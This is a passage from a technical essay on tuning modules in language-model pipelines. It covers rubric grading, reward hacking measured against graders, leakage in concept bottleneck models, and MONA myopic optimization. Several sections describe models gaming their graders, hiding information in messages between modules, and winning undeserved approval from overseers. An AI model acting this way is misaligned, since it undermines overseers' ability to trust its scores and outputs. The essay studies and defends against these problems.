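| Grader may not see | The retrieved passages, the final answer, the reference answer, or the query writer's reasoning | None | Builder |

"State of Mount Tamalpais, state of Mount Diablo" meets both requirements and breaks no prohibition, so it scores 12/12 (1). "Tamalpais Diablo California California" names both mountains but does not ask for their states, adds a fact and repeats a word, so it scores 3/12 (0.25). The grader can detect the added fact without information about where the mountains are, by checking whether "California" appears in the question. The ban on repetition would also have caught "gandhi gandhi" and "peace peace", which Google's question rewriter produced.

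The limits on what the grader sees keep the final result out of the score. A grader given the reference answer may favour queries that contain it, and a grader given the query writer's reasoning may be misled by a persuasive justification. The grader rates each query before the search runs, so a query can score 1 yet find nothing. This rating is a form of foresight approval, like the overseer's ratings in Karnofsky's proposal. A pipeline that searches several times would need a looser rule on added facts, since a second query may properly use what the first search found.

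### The tuning loop

A builder can tune the query writer on this specification as follows.

1. Ask two people to score the same few dozen queries with the rubric, and rewrite the criteria on which they disagree. Stoica and colleagues suggest a similar test for prompts: an ambiguous prompt is more likely to produce different outputs when a model answers it several times.
2. Collect questions from real use and set some aside for evaluation.
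3. Choose a grader for training and compare it with people, or with a stronger model, on a sample of outputs. Count undeserved credit separately from undeserved rejection.
4. Sample several queries for each training question and run the program checks.
5. Give the grader the remaining queries, with only the permitted information, and compute the scores.
6. Change the module by prompt search, supervised fine-tuning on the best queries, or reinforcement learning.
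7. At regular intervals, score the module on the evaluation questions with a stronger grader that plays no part in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps. Stop when the stronger grader's score stops rising, even if the training score is still going up.
8. Read some of the high-scoring queries. If any of them should not have scored well, correct the rubric and return to step 4.
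9. Freeze the query writer and use its outputs as inputs when tuning the next module.

This loop does not use the outcome metric. The builder would reintroduce it by revising the rubric to raise final accuracy, or by labelling each query according to whether the final answer was right.

### How a module can game its own score

A module can score well against its specification without doing its job. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by using reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They trained a single model rather than a pipeline, but the procedure is the same for one module with a rubric score. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the same answers, but their scores were used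 only for evaluation.

To separate real progress from undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 training steps at the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three frontier models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N},$$

where $N$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion and $J$ is 1 if all three models reject it. With the weak grader, the rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training score kept rising while the score from the frontier models levelled off. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weak grader on the medical questions, showed the same climb of about 25 points. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark,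 the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

The undeserved credit went to answers that only appeared to meet a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 cases. In 36.0% of them, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. These proportions were nearly the same for both graders, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which models' long evaluations of their own answers fooled the grader.

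The builder can respond to this pattern by splitting criteria that have several parts. "Names everything the question is about" in the worked specification is one example. A lenient grader might credit a query that mentions only one of the two mountains. A separate criterion for each name would be safer, but a person or another model would then have to write criteria for every question.

A better grader does not help with faults the rubric leaves out. On the medical questions, with the strong training grader, the three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including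 something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or undesirable content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance causes the problem, since it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. Their evidence is correlational, with one training run per setting, and they did not test whether adding penalties would help.

The worked specification would have the same weakness without its two prohibitions. A lenient grader might accept "California" as asking for the state, and both queries about the mountains would then score 1. The 100-character limit also helps because it leaves the query writer little room to add content the way Mahmoud and colleagues' models did.

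Another problem is that a module tuned for a long time against a single grader can adapt to that grader's particular preferences. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study this by planting known biases in a grader. Because the biases are known, they can identify when the training score diverges from real quality and compare how easily a model discovers each bias and how much it can gain from it. They also test an agent that reads training logs to detect when gaming begins. *Rubric Dropout* measures the problem as the gap between the training grader's scores and those of a stronger grader from a different model family, on questions unlike those in training.

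The simplest remedy is a stronger grader. It cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but it cost substantially more to run, and even in science the judges without a rubric preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of prompts. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so the model never optimizes exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. These last two methods could work together, because one changes the training and the other changes the text of the specification.

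Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sample ten answers to each question, and compute the average log-probability per token that the model gives these answers without the rubric ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$) and with it ($\ell^{\text{cond}}$). The signal is the average of

$$\Delta = \ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}},$$

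which is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model comes to answer without the rubric as it would with it. Within each run, its correlation with the frontier models' score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 training steps of that score. Under the weak grader, the training score gave no reason to stop at all. But the signal follows the score on the rubric, so it cannot detect a fault that the rubric omits.

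### How large should a module be?

Small modules are easier to specify and judge. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a holiday in Rome, where checking a plane reservation is easier than checking the whole trip, but they offer this as an intuition, without measurements. The intuition fits the finding that graders often credit a criterion when an answer meets only part of it, since a narrow job needs fewer criteria and each can be simpler.

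However, each split adds work, because every new module needs its own specification, evaluation questions, and comparison between its grader and human judgement, and someone must update all of these when the job changes. Suppose a builder divides the query writer into one module that lists the names in the question, another that identifies the property to look up, and a third that writes the query. A program could check most of the first module's work, and a grader could check the second's with a single criterion. But the builder would have to maintain three specifications instead of one. Stoica and colleagues also note that steps that are correct separately may still be inconsistent with one another.

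Merging modules can remove a local specification. If one model both writes the queries and answers the question, and the builder scores only whether the passages support the answer, the queries no longer have a specification and can take any form that helps. A builder who wants human-readable queries therefore has a reason to keep the query writer separate, even if a single module would be easier to tune.

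Splitting a criterion often takes less work than splitting a module. Separate criteria for Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo make the grader's task easier without adding an interface. Splitting the module makes more sense when the grader needs different information for different parts of the job, or when a program could check one part exactly. Stoica and colleagues also suggest that an LLM-based system could try different divisions into modules and keep the best. If it chose by the performance of the whole pipeline, the division itself would be tuned on the outcome metric.

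## What does pressure from the final result do to the messages between modules?

A message between modules can keep its name and format while its content changes, because tuning on the final result alone does not reward preserving the message's intended meaning. Researchers have measured this most carefully in two-step image classifiers. One module predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as a bird's wing colour, and another predicts the final label from those concepts alone. The message is a short list of numbers, each with a stated meaning, so researchers can compare every number with the truth. They call any extra content in these numbers leakage.

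### How a yes-or-no score can carry more than yes or no

Suppose a pipeline has to sort pictures into four equally common classes: crow, robin, cat and dog. The first module detects whether the picture shows a bird, and the second module picks the class from the first module's output. If that output is an exact yes or no, the second module can only guess between two animals, so it is right 50% of the time. But the output is usually a score between 0 and 1, and the scores might settle as follows.

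| Animal | Is it a bird? | Score | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | Yes | 0.9 | 1 |
| Robin | Yes | 0.8 | 1 |
| Cat | No | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dog | No | 0.1 | 0 |

The second module can now name every animal correctly. A person checking the concept predictions would not notice the change, because reading any score above 0.5 as "bird" gives the right answer for every picture. Rounding the scores before passing them on removes the difference between crow and robin scores, and accuracy returns to 50%.

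*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same pattern in trained models. Two of its datasets were designed so that the concepts gave no information about the final label. Models that passed on unrounded scores still classified the examples accurately, but rounding the scores lowered accuracy to about 0.5, the level of guessing.

### Three ways to train the same two modules

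Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained pipelines of this kind for two tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The module $g$ turns an image $x$ into concept scores $\hat c = g(x)$, and the module $f$ turns those scores into a label. The true concepts are $c$ and the true label is $y$. The losses $L_C$ and $L_Y$ measure how wrong the predicted concepts and label are.

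In independent training, each module learns from correct examples of its own job:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum L_C(g(x), c), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum L_Y(f(c), y).$$

Sequential training produces the same $\hat g$, but then trains $f$ on the scores that $\hat g$ actually gives, by minimizing $\sum L_Y(f(\hat g(x)), y)$. Joint training adjusts both modules at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum \big[L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x), c)\big].$$

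In joint training, $\lambda$ sets the weight on the concepts. At $\lambda = 0$ only the final label matters, and as $\lambda$ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Independent and sequential training score the first module only locally, while joint training also scores it on the outcome.

The animal example shows why joint training favours leakage. Suppose the first module initially scores both birds 0.9 and both other animals 0.1. With the usual logarithmic loss, moving the robin to 0.8 and the cat to 0.2 raises the average concept loss by about 0.06. The second module can then tell all four animals apart, which can lower the average label loss by as much as 0.69. With that full reduction, the change lowers the joint loss for any $\lambda$ below about 12. A smaller gap between the scores would raise the concept loss even less.

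In Koh and colleagues' results, bird errors are the share of wrong answers, and knee errors are root mean square errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Bird species error | Bird concept error | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
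| No concepts | 0.175 | None | 0.441 | None |

On the X-rays, using concepts did not worsen performance. On the birds, the locally trained pipelines did clearly worse than a network without concepts, and joint training closed about two thirds of the gap without making the concepts less accurate. On the X-rays, joint training raised concept error a little, by about as much as it varied between training runs. A builder who monitored only concept accuracy would have had no reason to object to joint training.

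These figures alone do not prove leakage on the birds, since slightly better concepts may also help to identify the species. Better evidence comes from replacing predicted concepts with true ones. Koh and colleagues found that correcting just two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, and that with all ten corrected, the independently trained pipeline did best. But when they lowered $\lambda$ to 0.01 on the X-rays, so that the final label dominated training, giving the second module the true concepts slightly increased its error, because it had learned to use scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named for.

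The concept labels also reduced errors caused by misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The network without concepts was wrong 62.7% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the three concept pipelines. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the background was a poor clue to the concept even though it predicted the species in training. Joint training kept this benefit, with an error of 48.2%, the same as independent training.

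### One concept that carries nearly the whole grade

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) repeated the X-ray experiment with only one concept at a time. A single feature such as bone spurs should predict the grade poorly, and a model that received its true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained pipelines had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. With all ten concepts, joint training had an error of 0.42, so a single score could predict the grade almost as well as ten. The first module had evidently put its own estimate of the arthritis grade into a score labelled as something else.

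Independent and sequential training gave errors of 0.56 to 0.79, close to those from the true concept. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that keeps the concepts meaningful. Sequential training matched the true concept on one feature and slightly beat it on the other nine. A message containing only the concept should not do this so consistently, so the result may indicate a further problem.

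Margeloiu and colleagues also estimated how much each bird attribute mattered to the second module's predictions, and compared these estimates with those for a model that received the true attributes. The agreement, measured by $R^2$ (where 1 is perfect), was 0.47 for sequential training and 0.24 for joint training. Scoring a module's outputs locally gives little information about how it produces them. Even with independent training, the first module's score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird instead of just the wing, although Margeloiu and colleagues caution that the available methods for tracing this may not suit such models.

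An incomplete set of concepts makes the pressure stronger. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which the label was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive. The concepts were the signs of the three numbers, but the interface had room for only two of them. When those two signs agree, which happens half the time, they settle the label. Otherwise the label depends on the missing sign, so a pipeline that passes on only the two signs can be right at most 75% of the time. Joint training nevertheless reached 0.999 on AUC, a measure of ranking on which guessing scores 0.5, while a model that received the two true signs scored 0.875. In the jointly trained model, each of the two concept scores also predicted the third sign, with an AUC of about 0.75.

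Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third, unlabelled score to represent the missing sign. Across repeated runs, the extra score did not reliably represent it, and the named scores still contained information about one another.

### Leakage without pressure on the first module

In sequential training, the first module finishes training before the second begins, so the final label can't influence its outputs. Mahinpei and colleagues still found leakage. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a module on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were both false for every remaining image. A second module learned to predict from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. The true concept values would have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the second module reached 69%.

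A score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. An 8 and a 1 are both not fours, but they may lie at different distances from that boundary, so the score also contains some information about the digit's shape. Tuning the second module on the final result was enough for it to learn to use this information, even though nobody had rewarded the first module for hiding anything in its message.

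The size of the effect depends on details that a builder might choose for unrelated reasons. In another of their tests, the true concepts predicted the label 74.5% of the time, and the scores from a sequentially trained module predicted it 95.9% of the time. Adding a standard function that maps each score to between 0 and 1 lowered the second figure to 89.5%.

Rounding removes the leak from the animal example, but it may not be enough when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through a set of digit images and recording which side each image fell on. Rounded values predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 55.8% accuracy from one such concept and 78.3% from 100. Unrounded scores for the same 100 concepts reached 92.4%. Each rounded value was accurate, but 100 yes-or-no answers together identify an image fairly precisely.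 A long structured message between modules can likewise reveal a good deal that its designer did not intend, even if each field is correct.

In the previous section's tuning loop for the query writer, as in sequential training, the builder freezes one module and uses its outputs to tune the next. This removes the pressure on the frozen module, but the next module can still exploit by-products if its own score depends on the final answer. The risk is lower when the score measures something narrower, such as whether the passages support the answer. Independent training avoids the problem by tuning the second module on correct messages, but these differ somewhat from the messages it later receives. Independent training also assumes that the modules have separate weights, since tuning one of two modules that share a model can change both.

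*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead changes the objective so that the model has to predict the message from the concept, as well as predicting the concept from the message, as usual. Scores of 0.9 for crows and 0.8 for robins would fail the added requirement, because the concept "bird" doesn't determine which score to expect. The requirement penalizes whatever the message contains beyond its concept.

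### Measuring how much a message carries

Researchers measure leakage with mutual information. $I(U;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $U$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before $U$ is known. If $Y$ is one of four equally likely animals, $H(Y) = 2$ bits. The true answer to "Is it a bird?" removes one bit, and the leaky score removes both.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define the concepts-task leakage of concept $i$ as the excess:

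$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\}}{H(y)}.$$

For the animals, this is $(2 - 1)/2 = 0.5$. A related measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much the scores for two concepts reveal about each other with how much the true concepts reveal about each other.

Parisini and colleagues showed that ordinary evaluation can miss a large difference between models. On a set of images of three-dimensional shapes, two jointly trained models, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the other with $\lambda = 0.01$, predicted every concept and every label correctly. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with true ones and compared each pipeline with a second module trained on true concepts. The model with $\lambda = 0.1$ matched this reference, but the model with $\lambda = 0.01$ was 67 percentage points less accurate. Two similar pairs on other datasets had gaps of 30 and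 14 points, despite nearly identical scores under ordinary evaluation.

Across eight sets of experiments, the correlation between the CTL score and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an earlier measure, which trains extra networks to predict one concept from another's score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. CTL was also close to zero for independently trained models with rounded concepts, where there should be no leakage. But CTL considers one concept at a time, so it would miss information that appears only when several scores are combined.

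The measures let Parisini and colleagues test what causes leakage, and each cause has a counterpart in other pipelines.

- Weak concept supervision, meaning a low $\lambda$, gave more leakage. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never to zero, and above about 10 the models often learned the final task badly. Rewards that mix a local score with the final answer's score, as some query writers' rewards do, probably reduce repurposing without removing it.
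- Leakage was greater when the message had more room than its meaning needed. Unbounded scores leaked more than scores between 0 and 1.
- Removing some of the relevant concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts describes, so training may push that information into a score for tumour grade.
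- A second module that was too simple for its job increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, apparently because the first module took over part of the work.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask a slightly different question, which is how much the message reveals about the label to someone who already knows the true concepts:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

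Their method trains one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the concepts and the message together. The difference in their average losses estimates the leakage. This measure can differ from CTL when a message loses some of its intended content and gains other content. If the bird score were high for crows and cats and low for robins and dogs, it would carry one bit about the animal, as the true concept does, so CTL would be zero. But someone who knew whether the animal was a bird could use the score to identify it, so Makonnen and colleagues' measure would be one bit. A check of concept accuracy would also catch this case, because the score would be right only half the time.

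The conditional measure is harder to estimate. Makonnen and colleagues tested it mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates mostly fell as they reduced the leakage, but how steadily they fell depended on the type of classifier. Some estimates were negative, though true leakage cannot be.

### Is leakage always a fault?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers have been wrong to try to eliminate leakage. The concepts available for a real task are almost always incomplete. A model limited to those concepts will be inaccurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model just because it is easy to interpret. Some information about the label therefore has to get through by another route.

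The paper proposes a kind of leakage called benign. Each message should divide into a part that holds the concept, which a person can edit, and a remainder that holds everything else relevant to the label. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for errors the pipeline makes when it receives the true concepts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid c)), y\big)\big],$$

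where $g(x \mid c)$ is the message after someone has replaced its concept part with the true values.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model had the 22 concept scores plus 500 unlabelled numbers that could hold anything. With the added penalty, it named the right species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra numbers. It predicted concepts about as well as the independent model, and correcting its concepts raised its accuracy further. The two models also mostly relied on the same concepts. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, they shared 4.3 on average, nearly as many as two runs of the independent model did (4.5). Without the penalty, the overlap fell to 2.0, and corrections had little effect on several leaky models.

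This is good evidence that a leaky pipeline can still be corrected, but weaker evidence that people can understand one. The additional 26 percentage points come largely from the 500 numbers, and the experiment does not show what they contain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no concept model can fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete. But a second module that receives only rounded concepts does base every prediction on them, so a person can see everything that went into its predictions, although they are worse. Whether accuracy or this visibility matters more depends on why the builder wanted concepts. Benign leakage is acceptable to someone who wants to correct an accurate classifier, but not to someone who needs to rule out that a medical recommendation depends on, for example, a patient's ethnicity. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that hidden shortcuts of this kind are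 a legitimate worry but treats them as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to address them.

There is also a dispute about what a good response to corrections proves. Some of the models that the paper cites represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for present and one for absent, and a correction selects the one that matches the truth. Training with random corrections may therefore reward such a model for putting more information about the label into that list. The final answer then improves after a correction partly because the selected list contains this extra information. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on two of five datasets, one of them the bird photographs. The model with 500 extra numbers is less exposed to the problem, since correcting a concept leaves those numbers unchanged.

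*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a position between the two. It accepts extra information about the label as useful when the concepts are incomplete and the builder controls that information well, but it treats information about one concept inside another concept's score as always undesirable. For a pipeline, this suggests putting extra information in its own declared field rather than letting it collect in fields with other names. Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with the spare score shows that adding a field is not enough. The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ may help, because it trains the second module on correct values in the named fields. When Espinosa Zarlenga applied it to a network with no separate training on concept accuracy, the neurons chosen for correction became fairly good predictors of their concepts.

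### When the message is text

Text leaves much more room for hidden signals than a score does. Ten words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form $10^{40}$ different queries, or about 133 bits, while a yes-or-no answer takes one. A good specification rules out most of these queries but not all. "State of Mount Tamalpais, state of Mount Diablo" and the same query with the mountains reversed both fully satisfy the specification in the previous section. A query writer and an answer writer tuned together could in principle use the order to signal yes or no. The next section describes an experiment with loan applications that tests for signals of this kind.

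The modules in between limit which signals get through. In the three-module pipeline, the answer writer receives the passages but not the query. A retriever that only matches words usually ignores their order, so a signal carried by word order would be lost before it reached the answer writer. The word "California" still affects the answer writer because it changes which passages the retriever returns. Builders can therefore limit repurposing by restricting what each module receives, even if they can't specify every aspect of the text.

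Because there are so many possible questions, Buck, Bulian and colleagues at Google first trained their question rewriter to paraphrase, using a large multilingual collection of texts and then a smaller collection of questions. Reinforcement learning on answer quality then moved it away from paraphrase. They found in *Ask the Right Questions* (2017) that it learned to repeat informative words and to do something like the search-engine technique of reducing words to their stems. This is an example of language drift, in which a model that starts out writing ordinary language gradually drops it because its reward does not depend on it.

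Google's rewriter turned the original question into odd ones that worked better for one particular downstream system but that people could no longer read easily. These questions do not seem to have hidden any new facts, whereas the answers that DeepRetrieval's query writer added from memory did bring new facts into the query. A check for fluent English would catch Google's rewriter but miss DeepRetrieval's additions, while a check for added facts would probably do the opposite.

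Pressure from the final result can also make a message lose its influence, as when the answer writer in Cao and colleagues' pipeline came to rely on its memory. In the terms of concept models, the answer writer had a side channel, a route from the question to the answer that bypasses the interface. Koh and colleagues considered adding a side channel to make up for missing concepts, but warned that nobody could then cleanly test the effect of changing one concept, because the side channel might carry information about the same concept. A pipeline that ends in a large language model already has a side channel, since the model sees the question and knows many answers.

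### How to test for repurposing

The simplest test is to edit the message and watch the final result. If replacing a message with a correct one makes the result worse, the downstream module was probably using something other than the stated meaning, as in the X-ray pipeline with the low $\lambda$. A builder can also make the message false, as Cao and colleagues did with their altered passages, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Changing the wording but not the meaning, for instance by having another language model paraphrase each query, should leave the result about the same. Rounding a concept score is a version of this edit, since 0.8 and 0.9 both mean "bird".

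A module can respond poorly to edits for reasons other than leakage. If it was tuned on imperfect messages, it may handle perfect ones badly because it has never seen any. Koh and colleagues also found that corrections helped less when the second module was linear, even in independently trained pipelines, and could not explain why. A good response does not rule out leakage either. Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing accuracy after all corrections with the accuracy of a module trained on true concepts. In the animal example, a person who corrects the score to 1 for every bird would get "crow" each time, so accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%. A module trained on true concepts also reaches only 50%, so the comparison would show no difference, but the fall in accuracy would indicate leakage.

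*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) applied a similar test to several agents trained together with reinforcement learning, and replaced each agent's concept estimates with the true values from the environment. It also compared joint training with sequential training, and presented the result as some assurance that the jointly trained agents were not succeeding by "hacking" their estimates.

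A builder can also swap in a module that has not been tuned with its neighbour. To test the query writer, the builder could give its queries to a different retriever or to a person to search with. To test the answer writer, the builder could give it passages that a person selected according to the retriever's specification. If performance drops sharply, the two original modules probably shared a convention that the specification does not describe. In the animal example, a new second module that knew only that high scores mean "bird" would be right half the time, while the original would always be right. A drop does not prove that the convention concealed anything, because a query writer may just suit one retriever's way of ranking documents. The large losses after changing retrievers in the experiment on mixed text and images suggest that this can happen.

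The third test compares $I(\hat C;Y)$, the information that the actual messages carry about the final answer, with $I(C;Y)$, the information in messages that follow the specification. For text, this requires reference messages, so people could write queries for several hundred questions according to the specification. The builder could then train one small classifier to predict the final answer from the people's queries and another to predict it from the module's. If the module's queries allow much better predictions, they contain something that the specification does not call for. The classifiers should have little general knowledge, because a large language model might answer the question from either query and hide the difference. They also need enough examples, because Makonnen and colleagues sometimes obtained negative estimates even with data they had designed themselves.

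A positive result does not always mean that the module needs retraining. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a large gap between unrounded and rounded scores as a sign that the concepts are wrong for the task, and asking experts to refine or replace them. Parisini and colleagues recommend checking for this before any tuning by training several different second modules on the true concepts. If none of them predicts the label well, the concepts leave out something the label depends on. In the question-answering pipeline, a builder could give the answer writer passages that fully meet the retriever's specification. If the answer writer still can't answer, the specification is missing something, and tuning on final answers would tend to supply it through the query or the model's memory.

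## Does training each step without credit for later results prevent this?

The tests in the previous section detect repurposing after tuning has caused it. A builder can also try to remove the cause with myopic optimization, which trains each step only on a score for that step, so that no later result can make a message more rewarding. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines this with an overseer's judgement of how useful each step will be, and compares the combination with ordinary reinforcement learning. This work at Google DeepMind gives a precise form to the arrangement that Byrnes had examined, and one of its experiments is in effect a two-module pipeline.

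### Hacks that need one step and hacks that need several

Reward hacking means scoring high in a way the designer would reject. Farquhar and colleagues classify it by the number of steps it needs, where a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. Single-step hacking needs only one undesired action. A chatbot that flatters its users is an example, because each flattering reply earns its own good rating. Multi-step hacking needs at least two steps to get the high reward, and no single step is enough. The animal classifier in the previous section is an example of this, since giving crows and robins different scores gains nothing until the second module learns to tell those scores apart.

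Multi-step hacks are harder for an overseer to detect than single-step ones, because there are many more sequences of actions than single actions, and an early action can corrupt the evidence the overseer uses to judge later ones. A long plan can also lead to situations no person has seen before. Go has an exact rule for who wins, so the result could show that AlphaGo's strange move 37 was good. When the reward is imperfect, a strange strategy may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward, and people often cannot tell which.

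MONA is meant to leave only single-step hacking. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say this aim rests on the assumptions that one action is easier to evaluate than a long sequence, and that single-step hacks usually do less damage because the builder can choose steps small enough to limit the effect of each. They argue for both assumptions but give no measurements for either.

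### The ordinary objective and the myopic one

Let $r_i$ be the reward for step $i$ of an episode with $T$ steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a_i$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic optimization keeps only the first term, $\mathbb{E}[r_i]$, which is the same as setting $\gamma$ to 0. A purely myopic agent has no reason to prepare for later steps. If only the final answer earned a reward, a query writer trained this way would learn nothing at all.

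MONA fills the gap with a second kind of reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_i^I + r_i^A\big].$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the task's own instantaneous reward, which is often zero until the last step. The foresight approval $r_i^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In ordinary training, the optimizer supplies the foresight by reinforcing any early action that leads to high later rewards, whether or not anyone understands why it works. MONA relies on the overseer's foresight instead, so training favours a long plan only if each of its steps makes sense to the overseer.

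The approval must not depend on the action's later effects. In the most cautious version, overseers ask whether the action would help them complete the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues used a less restrictive version in their main experiments, in which the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, but doesn't see what the agent does next. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a whole research team, and can spend longer on one judgement than the task itself takes. The agent may also explain its action first, though this gives it another way to win undeserved approval. In the discussion under the post, one of the paper's co-authors recommended that when an agent operates a computer, the overseer should see the immediate result of each action, to avoid simple mistakes. Following that advice, a grader could see the passages that a query retrieves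 but not the final answer.

Scoring every step is not enough to make training myopic, because an ordinary reinforcement learner still gives early steps credit for later rewards. It therefore learns steps that look good and also set up a high final score. The training of Ma and colleagues' query writer is not myopic, because its reward includes the accuracy of the final answer. In Farquhar and colleagues' three experiments, myopic and ordinary training used identical step scores and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. Myopic training requires a small change to the code. The agent completes whole episodes as usual, and the program then splits each episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs a standard update.

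How well the agent can perform depends on the approval reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if $r_i^A$ equals the future reward an expert would collect by taking over after the action, MONA does at least as well as the expert in every situation. This is because MONA picks the best single action given that the expert will continue. They also prove that MONA is optimal if the expert is. Both proofs assume perfect training and apply to the measured reward, which may not match what the designer wants.

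### What the agent has an incentive to control

The safety argument rests on a theorem about causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which quantities affect which others. Some of these quantities are the agent's utilities, the rewards that its objective adds up. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues shows that this incentive exists exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the quantity, to a utility.

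Let $s_i$ be the state of the environment just after action $a_i$. In Theorem 3.1, Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent taking action $a_i$ has a control incentive over all the states $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and all the rewards $r_i, \dots, r_T$. A MONA agent has one over only $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. For ordinary training, the proof follows the chain

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j,$$

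which reaches a utility for every later step $j$. For MONA, a chain that ends in a utility can only run from the action, through the state just after it, to one of that step's own two rewards. The action still affects later states, but no utility for this decision lies beyond them.

In the question-answering pipeline, the query affects the passages, which affect the answer. If the query writer's objective includes the accuracy of the answer, putting "California" in the query can therefore raise its score. These later effects don't change its score if the objective is only a reviewer's rating of the query.

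The theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to control the approval itself, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. It also depends on the diagram being right. Computing the approval score by running the rest of the episode lets later results affect the reward again, and multi-step hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues tried this with a frozen model. The theorem covers only what training rewards, not what a trained model will do.

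### Writing tests and then code

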